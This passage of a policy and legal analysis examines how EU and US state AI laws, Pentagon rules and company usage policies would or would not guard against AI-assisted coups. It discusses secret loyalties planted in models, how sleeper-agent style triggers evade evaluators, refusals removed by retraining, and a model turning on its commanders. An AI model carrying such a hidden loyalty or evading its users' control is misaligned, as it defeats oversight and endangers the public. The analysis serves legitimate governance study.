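Other suppliers focus on complete systems. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes two that work on projects funded by the European Defence Fund. Germany's Hensoldt is involved in an €18 million project and develops AI that adapts to military environments with little data. Spain's Indra leads a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Indra also markets its IndraMind product for both defence operations and civil infrastructure. Lutz Abel's *IT-related legal challenges for defense companies with dual-use products*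 notes that serving both markets generally brings a supplier under the Act.

The usual arrangement for general-purpose models is therefore probably a commercial model that the supplier installs privately, sometimes after fine-tuning. The developer's duties apply most clearly in that case. The developer of specialised military software may well have no duties under the Act, because the system is excluded and the model inside it is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

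### What checks on the developer could detect

A secret loyalty in a commercial model would reach both public and military customers, so one successful inspection before release could protect them all. Under the code, providers check training data for signs of tampering and test both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The tendencies Samwald and colleagues list include acting without regard for the law and colluding with other AI systems. The tests must reduce the chance that the model hides its behaviour from evaluators. Independent evaluators must normally take part and, where appropriate, have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

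None of these is a specific test for loyalty. An evaluator who never tried the right trigger would have found nothing wrong with Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agent" models. The code requires state-of-the-art methods, but a careful company could use them and still miss a well-hidden loyalty.

The code's definition of insider threats includes "senior management", so a company must plan for sabotage by its own executives. Davidson and co-authors consider company leaders the most likely people to plant a secret loyalty. These leaders usually control the budgets and careers of the staff who would investigate them. The code encourages oversight by a board committee and discourages retaliation against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global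 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Protecting model weights makes it harder for a faction to steal a model or alter it secretly. Providers must keep a register of where they store unreleased weights, encrypt them and limit who has access. These measures would do little to stop a general whose ministry had bought a copy, because the ministry would be an authorised user. The code also waives its security measures for any model less capable than one the public can already download.

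Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models give attackers more ways into military systems and that armies may need to insulate their AI from these models. That would make it harder for a company executive to plant a loyalty in an army's AI, but it would also push armies towards models trained only for them, where the Act's duties may not apply. Which danger is greater depends on whether the developer's checks work better than the defence ministry's.

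### What the developer cannot see or stop

Once a model is running on a classified network, its developer may receive no logs and know little about the software around it. The code allows for this by requiring providers to document how a model fits into other systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it.

Incident reports have the same weakness because the deadlines start when the provider learns of its model's involvement. The provider then has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues include media and police reports among the sources that providers should review for incidents. In a coup, the provider would probably learn from the news what its model had done, after the takeover had succeeded or failed.

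A bloodless takeover might not be a reportable incident. If soldiers used a model to find and detain legislators without injuring anyone, the most relevant category of incident would be a breach of EU fundamental rights law. The government could argue that EU law did not govern the operation, so nobody had breached it.

The Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks or to recall the model from the market. The provider could stop selling and supporting the model, but it could not retrieve a copy from an army's servers without the army's cooperation. A government would also argue that a recall affected its competence over national security.

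A provider could try to set limits before the sale. The code mentions licence restrictions and training a model to refuse certain requests, and a company could in principle train its model to refuse to help detain legislators. But an army that holds the weights can remove that refusal by retraining the model, and the supplier may not want to impose such limits. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Space War that the defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" to make decisions than a company supplying a technology.

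The developer would have more control if the army used the model through the developer's servers, because it could monitor requests, subject to secrecy rules, and cut off access during an illegal takeover. Armies have good reasons to avoid this, since the developer, or a foreign government with influence over it, could disable their AI during a war. It would also give the developer's leaders power over the army's AI, which would be dangerous if they were planning a coup themselves.

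## How California, New York and Illinois exclude lawful federal activity

California, New York and Illinois let AI developers leave "lawful activity of the federal government" out of the risks they must manage. The exclusion does not exempt any agency, contract or model. A company that sells to the Pentagon keeps all its duties under the three laws, but those duties do not cover some of the dangers that could result from the sale.

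### An exclusion inside a definition

All three laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. In California's SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, catastrophic risk does not include "a foreseeable and material risk from" three sources, one of which is lawful federal activity. California repeats these words in its Labor Code, where they limit what whistleblowers can report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois statute use the same phrase in their definitions.

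Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that serve only military or security purposes. The American clause instead excludes a risk, so the law still covers the model. If the army and the public use the same model, its developer must still assess whether a terrorist could use it to make a nerve agent.

The American clause is also wider than Europe's in one respect, because it covers all lawful federal activity, including tax collection and immigration enforcement. Neither SB 53 nor the laws modelled on it specify whether a private contractor's work for an agency counts as federal activity.

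The exclusion makes most sense for a few federal programmes that would otherwise fit the definition. A nuclear weapons laboratory might use a frontier model in its design work, and a military cyber unit might let a model attack an enemy network without human supervision. Without the exclusion, a developer would have to treat its own government's weapons programme as a catastrophic risk and work to prevent it.

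Many coups would fall outside the definition even without the exclusion. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a cyberattack, murder or theft does not count if a human directs the model to commit it, however large the harm. An attack in which a general ordered an AI to break into the election authority's servers would therefore not count. The exclusion matters only when the harm is large enough to qualify and an AI acts without supervision, escapes control or helps with a weapon of mass destruction.

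A secret loyalty could meet those conditions. If a model bought by the army turned on its commanders, it would be evading its user's control, and it could kill enough people to qualify. The developer could hardly call that a risk from lawful federal activity, because it would come from how someone trained the model, not from the army's decision to use it.

### How the exclusion entered SB 53

The exclusion was a late addition to SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version of the bill without it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it on 5 September. The committee's 11 September analysis lists the exclusion among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

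The committee did not give a separate reason for the federal exclusion or attribute it to a particular opponent. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported it.

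Other changes between July and September probably weakened the law more as a protection against coups:

| Provision | July 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of events | A single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "A single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out or assisting an attack | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Other serious crimes | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight" |
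| Tampering with model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
| Assessments of in-house use | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Lawful federal activity | Included | Excluded |

Under the July text, a months-long plot could have counted as a "scheme", and an AI that helped officers hack a parliament would have been assisting a cyberattack. A developer would also have had to report that an insider had secretly altered its model, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill had its own casualty and damage thresholds, so its main duties would usually not have covered a bloodless coup.

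Lawmakers knew that AI could concentrate power. The committee's September analysis quotes a warning that people who control powerful systems "may use them to suppress dissent" and spread propaganda. The analysis lists this as a systemic risk of AI, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not include systemic risks.

The federal exclusion attracted little public criticism. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared in print only late the week before its hearing. A summary posted online after the signing, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, describes the exclusion as new but does not discuss its merits.

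Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, made the most direct objection in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), arguing that lawful federal acts can still endanger people. Luskin's example is the testing of atomic bombs in Nevada, which was lawful and caused deaths and lasting illness. The objection applies equally to autocratic entrenchment, where each step may be legal.

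New York and Illinois then copied the definition in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. From that date, an amendment that California lawmakers had less than a week to consider in committee will apply in three states. Davis Wright Tremaine says the laws have become a national standard in practice, because developers deploy the same models everywhere.

### What the exclusion removes from each duty

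Most of the duties in these laws refer to catastrophic risk, so the exclusion narrows them too. The other duties still apply to models that the federal government uses.

| Duty | Uses the definition? | What remains when the user is a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Mostly | Risks from unlawful use, and security for unreleased weights |
| Basic transparency report | No | Release date, intended uses and general restrictions |
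| Risk summaries in that report | Yes | Risks from unlawful use |
| Summaries of in-house use | Yes | Risks from the developer's own use of its models |
| Reports of tampering or loss of control that hurts someone | No | The full duty |
| Reports of catastrophic harm | Yes | Harm from unlawful activity |
| Whistleblowing about dangers | Yes, in California's and Illinois's AI laws | Dangers from unlawful activity |
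| Whistleblowing about breaches of the AI law | No | Full protection |

The basic transparency report could reveal something about military sales. A developer must publish one whenever it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party, and the laws make no exception for government customers. A substantially modified version for the Pentagon would therefore need its own report. However, the report only has to list "generally applicable" restrictions on use. If a company bans mass surveillance in its public terms but waives the ban for one agency, it can publish the ban without mentioning the waiver.

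The exclusion limits incident reporting less. If a drone running a frontier model went out of control and injured a soldier during a lawful exercise, the developer would still have to report it to the state. But an AI that obeyed illegal orders in a coup would not be out of control, so the developer would have to report the event only if it met the definition of catastrophic harm.

For whistleblowers, the exclusion matters most in California. The state's general employment law protects staff who report violations of the law, but not those who report a lawful danger. SB 53 extends protection to reports of lawful dangers by "covered employees", who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, but it excludes lawful federal activity. An engineer who feared that an agency was lawfully assembling an automated force answerable to one official would therefore have no clear protection.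 If the engineer had reasonable cause to believe that officials were breaking the law, the general law would probably apply.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's protections cover only employees, not the contractors AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Illinois's AI law contains the same exclusion, but the state protects workers better through its general Whistleblower Act, which the General Assembly amended in the same bill. That act also protects anyone who tells a government agency in good faith about an employer's practice that poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic or unlawful. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, although the state's general employment law also covers dangers to the public.

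California protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, "a federal authority" or certain people inside the company. Luskin finds it unclear whether the attorney general is California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. During a self-coup, an employee who reported to the federal attorney general might be informing a member of the government carrying it out.

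### Whether a coup can count as lawful activity

The exclusion could in practice cover a coup, even though a coup is illegal by definition. Developers assess risks when they release a model, months or years before anyone could misuse it, and all they can see then is a government agency making an ordinary purchase.

The word "lawful" can be read in two ways. A developer might have to include in its assessment the danger that officials could later break the law. Or it might be allowed to assume that federal agencies will act legally until there is clear evidence that they have not. The following hypothetical sequence of events shows how much the results differ. It ends with enough deaths to meet the casualty threshold, so only the meaning of "lawful" is in doubt.

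| Date | Event | If the developer must foresee abuse | If it may assume legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Pentagon buys a new frontier model | Risk of later abuse counts | Excluded |
| 1 September 2027 | The Pentagon connects it to personnel files, camera networks and armed drones | Counts, and is easier to foresee | Excluded |
| 10 January 2028 | The president declares an emergency after riots | Counts | Excluded, unless the declaration is plainly invalid |
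| 12 January 2028 | Troops and drones surround Congress | Counts | Disputed |
| 20 January 2028 | The president defies a court order to withdraw, and unsupervised drones kill 60 people | Counts | Counts |

The wording favours the approach that includes future abuse. The laws exclude a risk "from" lawful activity, and the danger that a president will defy a court comes from unlawful activity, even if the government bought the equipment legally. Risk assessments also routinely consider customers who break the law, such as when a company tests whether its model could help someone make a bioweapon.

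However, American courts tend to presume that officials have performed their duties properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. A developer could cite that presumption to justify leaving the federal government out of its list of possible abusers. It would also have a commercial reason to do so, since few companies want to publish an assessment of the risk that their largest customer will attempt a coup.

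In practice, the more permissive approach would probably prevail. Developers choose their own methods and thresholds, and the laws do not penalize misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. To punish a company for the omission, a state attorney general would need to persuade a judge that illegal conduct by the federal government had been foreseeable. The new office that runs New York's law could reduce the uncertainty by making rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, says that these could include further reporting requirements.

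Even a developer that took future abuse seriously would have no duty to reassess on most of the dates in the table. The laws require an assessment when the company releases a new or substantially modified model, and a review of the framework once a year. An emergency declaration doesn't trigger either one. The developer's next firm duty would be to report the deaths after 20 January, with a deadline of between 24 hours and 15 days, and the takeover might be over by then.

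The legality of the middle steps can remain unclear for months. In June 2025 President Donald Trump took command of about 4,000 members of California's National Guard, a part-time force normally under Governor Gavin Newsom, and sent troops to Los Angeles against Newsom's wishes. In September a federal judge ruled that the administration had broken the law that limits the use of soldiers as police, but an appeals court then put the ruling on hold. A company whose software those troops were using could not have known that summer whether it was supporting lawful federal activity.

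The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity should not bring a self-coup within the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The ruling gives former presidents broad protection from criminal prosecution for their official acts, but it does not make illegal acts lawful.

The exclusion applies most clearly to autocratic entrenchment. If Congress authorised an agency to monitor political groups with AI, and the courts upheld the statute, the monitoring would be lawful under any interpretation of the term. Developers could leave it out of their assessments even if it helped the governing party stay in power for decades.

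### The contract-conflict clause in SB 53

Under section 5(d) of SB 53, in the text from AGORA, the Act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. This clause can displace any duty in the Act, including whistleblower protection, whereas the lawful-activity exclusion narrows one definition.

"Strictly" probably means that the developer cannot obey both the contract and the state law, so a duty that is only inconvenient or expensive would still apply. "To the extent" means that the developer is excused only from the conflicting duty. A secret contract for one model would not release it from its duties on its other models.

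Suppose an intelligence agency orders a substantially modified version of a frontier model, and the contract forbids the developer to reveal its existence to anyone outside the agency. SB 53 would require the developer to publish a transparency report when it delivers the model. Even a heavily redacted report would reveal that the version exists, so the developer could not comply with both the contract and SB 53, and the contract would override the reporting requirement.

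A milder secrecy term might not have that effect. A long-standing Pentagon clause stops contractors from releasing unclassified information about their work without a contracting officer's approval. There would be no strict conflict if the officer approved a redacted report, but if the officer refused, the developer would have a much stronger claim to rely on Section 5(d).

Other common contract terms would not displace state law. Many federal contracts for commercial products require the supplier to comply with applicable state laws, which supports applying SB 53. A term that lets an agency use a model for any lawful purpose would not conflict with SB 53 either, because the developer could still assess the model and publish its framework. If the framework promised safeguards that the contract removed, the developer could usually amend the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

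Leaders planning a coup could exploit this clause. The agency and the developer write the contract themselves, and SB 53 does not require them to show that a secrecy term serves national security. A company executive and an official working together could therefore release the company from a duty under SB 53 by agreeing to a contract term that conflicts with it. There would be a written contract, but its terms might keep it secret from the people who would object.

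Section 5(d) covers only contracts directly between the government and the frontier developer. On its terms, it would not apply if an agency obtained the model through a cloud provider or a defence contractor.

New York and Illinois have no equivalent to California's contract clause. Section 1425 of New York's amended law, in the version from the New York State Senate, sets only the law's territorial scope, applying it to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The exceptions in section 1426 cover academic research at accredited universities and Empire AI, the state's public computing consortium. Developers who face a conflict in New York or Illinois must rely on the US Constitution and federal secrecy law, which override state law anyway.

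### Redactions for national security

All three laws let a developer redact its published documents when "necessary" to protect US national security. Developers may also redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, or to comply with other laws. The July 2025 version of SB 53 already had this redaction rule, so the rule predates the federal exclusion.

The developer decides what to redact without first asking a federal agency or the state. It must describe the character of each redaction, justify it as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader might learn that the developer had removed a passage about a government deployment, but not which agency it was or what the model was doing.

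The redaction rule covers documents that developers publish. It does not mention the confidential summaries of in-house use that large developers send to the state, so a company would need another legal ground, such as federal classification rules, to omit material from them. States can more easily demand candour in these summaries because they are exempt from public-records requests. However, the summaries cover only the developer's own use of its models, so an army's use would not normally appear in them.

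The independent auditors in Illinois will see the unredacted versions, but the developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying. The state agency and the attorney general receive only a redacted version of the audit report. State law also cannot authorise anyone to see classified information, so an auditor without federal clearance would not see the most sensitive military material.

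A state attorney general who suspected an improper redaction could sue the company for failing to publish a compliant document. The federal government could then ask the court to exclude the evidence by claiming that it contained state secrets, even if the dispute was about the government's own abuse.

### What the Constitution lets states regulate

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it or obstructs its purpose. Under Section 5(e) of SB 53, the Act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. An executive order has much less force than a federal statute. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Trump signed an order "aiming to override state AI laws" a week before New York's law. The president can direct federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court but cannot repeal them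 alone.

A related doctrine, intergovernmental immunity, protects the federal government from state control. It dates to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank. Under the modern rule, a state may not regulate the United States directly, or discriminate against it or the companies it deals with. In 2022 the Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at one nuclear site to claim compensation for illness, because the law imposed costs on federal contractors that other employers did not face.

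California therefore could not order the army to assess its AI for coup risk or forbid it to buy a particular model. The state can regulate private companies that sell to the army if it treats them like other companies. The frontier AI laws do this, since their duties depend on computing power and revenue, not on who the customer is.

Federal contractors can still sometimes argue that they are immune from a state law that applies to everyone. In 2022 a federal appeals court blocked California from applying its ban on private detention centres to those that held immigrants for the federal government, because the ban would have given the state control over a federal operation. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a contractor building on an air force base to get a state licence, because that would let the state second-guess the federal government's choice of builder.

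The Arkansas case could support a challenge to the New York and Illinois laws. Both states forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, which somewhat resembles a licensing requirement. But the states ask mainly for names, addresses and owners and do not judge whether a company is fit to work, so a court would probably see less interference with federal purchasing than in the Arkansas case.

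A duty to assess and disclose risks is easier to defend than a ban, because the government can still buy and use the model. The Constitution therefore probably did not require lawmakers to exclude all lawful federal activity. They could have told developers to consider how any government, whether federal, state or foreign, might use a model to seize power illegally. A requirement that covered only the federal government would have invited a claim of discrimination. Cautious lawmakers still had a reason for the exclusion, because the federal government could argue that published assessments of military risks interfered with its operations.

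### Governors, state police and the National Guard

The exclusion covers only the federal government. It does not cover governors, state or city police, state election officials or foreign armies, so a developer must include the risks from their activities, even lawful ones, if the harm meets the rest of the definition.

This makes the laws slightly better suited to addressing abuse within a state than a national coup. In 1934, for example, Louisiana's governor, an ally of the political boss Huey Long, sent National Guard soldiers to occupy the voter registration office in New Orleans during a political struggle with the city's mayor. If a governor did the same with autonomous drones, the lawful-activity exclusion would not protect the developer. But unless the operation caused mass casualties or enormous property damage, the developer would have no catastrophic risk to report.

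The National Guard can move in and out of the exclusion, because its chain of command changes:

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Federal activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | No |
| Duty under Title 32 of the US Code | Governor | Federal government | Unclear |
| Federal service under Title 10 | President | Federal government | Yes |

Title 32 is difficult because a governor can command troops on a mission that the president requested. In 2025 several governors sent Guard units to Washington, DC, under Title 32. The exclusion covers activity "of the federal government", and a state could reasonably argue that troops under a governor's command are acting for the state. The developer could answer that everything about the mission except its chain of command was federal. The District of Columbia has no governor, and its own Guard answers to the president.

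A president can quickly move a National Guard unit from state to federal control. If California's Guard used an AI system under the governor on Monday and the president took command on Tuesday, the same soldiers and software would become part of federal activity. The exclusion would apply only if the president had acted lawfully, which may be uncertain, as it is for the Los Angeles deployment. Courts can sometimes settle the question before the troops finish their work. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy Guard troops in the Chicago area while Illinois's challenge continued.

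### Defence work under the Colorado and Texas laws

Colorado wrote a much broader exemption than California's. Its AI Act of 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about hiring, lending and housing. It exempted work under contracts with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and NASA, along with AI acquired for a federal agency. The exemption did not apply to systems used for decisions about employment or housing.

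Colorado thus excluded the work itself, as the EU does, while California excludes only a category of risk. A developer covered by Colorado's exemption would have had no duties under the Act for a Pentagon system that selected people for surveillance. Lawmakers postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026, before it took effect, they appear to have replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions.

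Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no general exemption for defence work. It bans a few harmful practices but does not require developers to manage catastrophic risk. Its limits on government use, including a ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour, apply only to state and local bodies, so they do not cover federal agencies even without an exemption.

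One Texas provision comes closer to addressing coups than anything in the frontier laws. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the sole intent" of impairing rights that the US Constitution guarantees, and it applies even without deaths or property damage. A company that built a tool only to stop people from voting could violate it. But "sole intent" is very hard to prove, because almost any surveillance or military system also has a legitimate use, and a general-purpose model has many.

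## The rules that govern military and intelligence AI instead

Other rules, including Pentagon directives, criminal law, suppliers' contracts and human rights treaties, still apply to the military and intelligence uses that AI laws leave out. Most can restrain a junior officer who misuses AI, but they are much weaker against a president, prime minister or defence minister, who can often rewrite a rule, waive it or replace the people who enforce it.

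| Rule | Who made it | Who enforces it | Who can change it | When it usually takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Defense Department | Defense Department | The department's leaders | Before a weapon enters service |
| 2024 US framework for national-security AI | White House | The agencies that use the AI | The president | Before and during use |
| US federal model review | The president | Nobody, as it is voluntary | The president | Before a model's release |
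| US limits on troops at home | Congress | Federal prosecutors and courts | Congress | Mostly afterwards |
| US duty to refuse clearly illegal orders | Congress, presidents and military courts | Individual soldiers, then courts-martial | Congress and, in part, the president | When the order arrives |
| Company usage terms | AI companies | The same companies | The company and its customer | Mostly afterwards |
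| European Convention on Human Rights | European governments | National courts and the court in Strasbourg | All members together, though any one can leave | Mostly afterwards |
| EU data protection law | EU lawmakers | National regulators and courts | EU lawmakers | Mostly afterwards |
| Approval of surveillance in Europe | National parliaments | Ministers, judges or independent bodies | National parliaments | Usually before surveillance begins |

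### White House and Pentagon rules in the United States

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person has to approve each shot. A group of senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, both before development and again before the weapons enter service.

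This review would make it hard for a general to build a private drone force, because officials outside the general's command would have to approve it. It would do much less to stop a defence secretary, because the reviewers work for the secretary and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress requires the department to report changes to the directive but has no vote on them. The directive does not cover cyber tools or unarmed drones, so it would not apply to software that tracked down legislators.

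The Biden administration's national-security AI framework of October 2024 addressed surveillance more directly. It prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. The word "solely" left a large gap, since an agency watching an opposition group could usually cite another reason. The framework also prohibited agencies from using AI to remove human control over the president's nuclear decisions. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and train its operators. An agency's own chief AI officer could waive those steps, and the framework gave citizens no right to sue.

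The framework's present status is unclear. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had led to it and ordered a review of the policies that followed from that order, but he did not revoke the framework itself at the time. The Pentagon's approach has since changed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In the strategy, he also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

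Separate White House guidance from April 2025 requires civilian agencies to test AI, assess its impact and arrange human oversight before using it for decisions with serious effects on people. The guidance exempts AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. The 2024 framework was supposed to cover that category. If agencies no longer follow that framework, no general executive rule requires them to manage the risks of the AI most useful in a coup.

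All these rules come from the executive branch, so a president can withdraw them without a vote in Congress. That is one reason some groups, including the Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, want Congress to set limits on military AI by statute.

### Federal review of new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to show the government their most powerful models before release. Security agencies can have access for up to 30 days but cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, runs the classified tests of these models. Another firm, Alston & Bird, says the order disclaims any power to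 license models.

The administration completed the detailed framework in August but kept it secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that mainly large companies have read it and that a coalition from the left and right wants it published. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covers. A company that depends on federal contracts might not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

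In principle, government reviewers could look for a secret loyalty before any agency adopted the model. That would be a useful check on a company executive, because the reviewers would not work for the company. But public accounts of the review emphasise cyber capabilities, and the reviewers work for the president. The review might slightly help a president who was planning a self-coup, because it can give the executive branch up to a month with a model that the public, Congress and the courts do not yet have. Davidson and co-authors count exclusive access to advanced AI among the main dangers.

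### Soldiers at home and the duty to refuse illegal orders

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. In 2025, a federal judge found that the administration had broken this law in Los Angeles. The Act applies whatever equipment the soldiers use, so an army unit that used AI to find and arrest protesters could violate it. But the armed forces may lend equipment to civilian police and share information they gathered in normal operations, so federal police could probably use military software to make the same arrests.

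The most important exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against a rebellion or when ordinary means cannot enforce federal law. In 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia under an earlier version of the law. Courts today might review an obvious abuse, but probably not within hours. The Act does not authorise a president to close Congress or cancel an election. Another federal law makes it a crime to station troops at polling places except to repel armed enemies.

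Federal prosecutors enforce these criminal laws, and they answer to the president, who can also pardon offenders. Prosecutions under the Posse Comitatus Act have been extremely rare. In practice the law works mainly through lawsuits and through officers who take legal advice before they act. Legal advice can work quickly. In Seoul, military lawyers' objections were enough to delay the seizure of the election commission's servers. But political leaders can replace the lawyers, and Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the US Army and Air Force in February 2025.

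American soldiers must obey lawful orders and may be punished for obeying clearly unlawful ones. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, soldiers should presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can go to prison. The president issues the manual by executive order, and so can change some of the rules about when to disobey. German law is stricter and forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime.

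The duty to refuse illegal orders has become politically sensitive in the United States. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence agencies, released a video reminding service members that they could refuse such orders. Trump called the video seditious, and the Pentagon began investigating one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain.

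When software carries out an order, only the few people still involved, such as the officer who launches a drone, have a duty to refuse it if it is unlawful. A court-martial can try those people but has no jurisdiction over the software.

Those people may also find it harder to recognise an illegal order. A soldier at the door of a parliament can see whom he is being told to remove, but an operator who loads a file of coordinates, or an analyst who asks a model to locate 40 phone numbers, may see nothing patently illegal. The presumption that orders are lawful would then favour compliance.

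Colonel Cho decided to hold back reinforcements in Seoul once he could see what was happening, but engineers would also have to decide months in advance which orders an automated unit should reject. Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to review new weapons, but it doesn't require a weapon to recognise an unlawful order and refuse it. An army could voluntarily build this ability into its systems, but the people planning a coup might have the authority to remove it.

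### What AI companies forbid

AI companies restrict their models mainly by training them to refuse some requests and by making customers agree to a usage policy. Some companies publish the principles behind the training.

Anthropic's principles come closest to a rule against coups. Its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to refuse to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts and elections can still hold that person to account, and whether the action depends on concealment. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life.

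The principles in Anthropic's constitution may not fully apply to its models for governments. The constitution covers general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has only some of the protections in the commercial version, which can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The tool in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

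Government models can have weaker refusals for ordinary reasons. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An intelligence analyst or a weapons inspector would run into many more such refusals, so government customers will reasonably ask for models that refuse less. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those models would still refuse to help with a coup.

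### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

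In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human involvement. On surveillance, he objected that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In the past, no agency could have read all this data, but AI could combine it into a profile of almost anyone, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent that.

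The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders should set the limits. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to one of its limits if officials phoned for permission. The Pentagon regarded this as giving Anthropic a role in operational decisions. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

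Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industrial supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Both gave the military up to six months to stop using Claude.

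Anthropic then received two formal letters, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law. Congress assigned disputes under these laws to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue in both San Francisco and Washington, DC.

| | San Francisco district court | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2010, about an "adversary" who may sabotage a system | A 2018 law, about "any person" who may manipulate a product |
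| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its views | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
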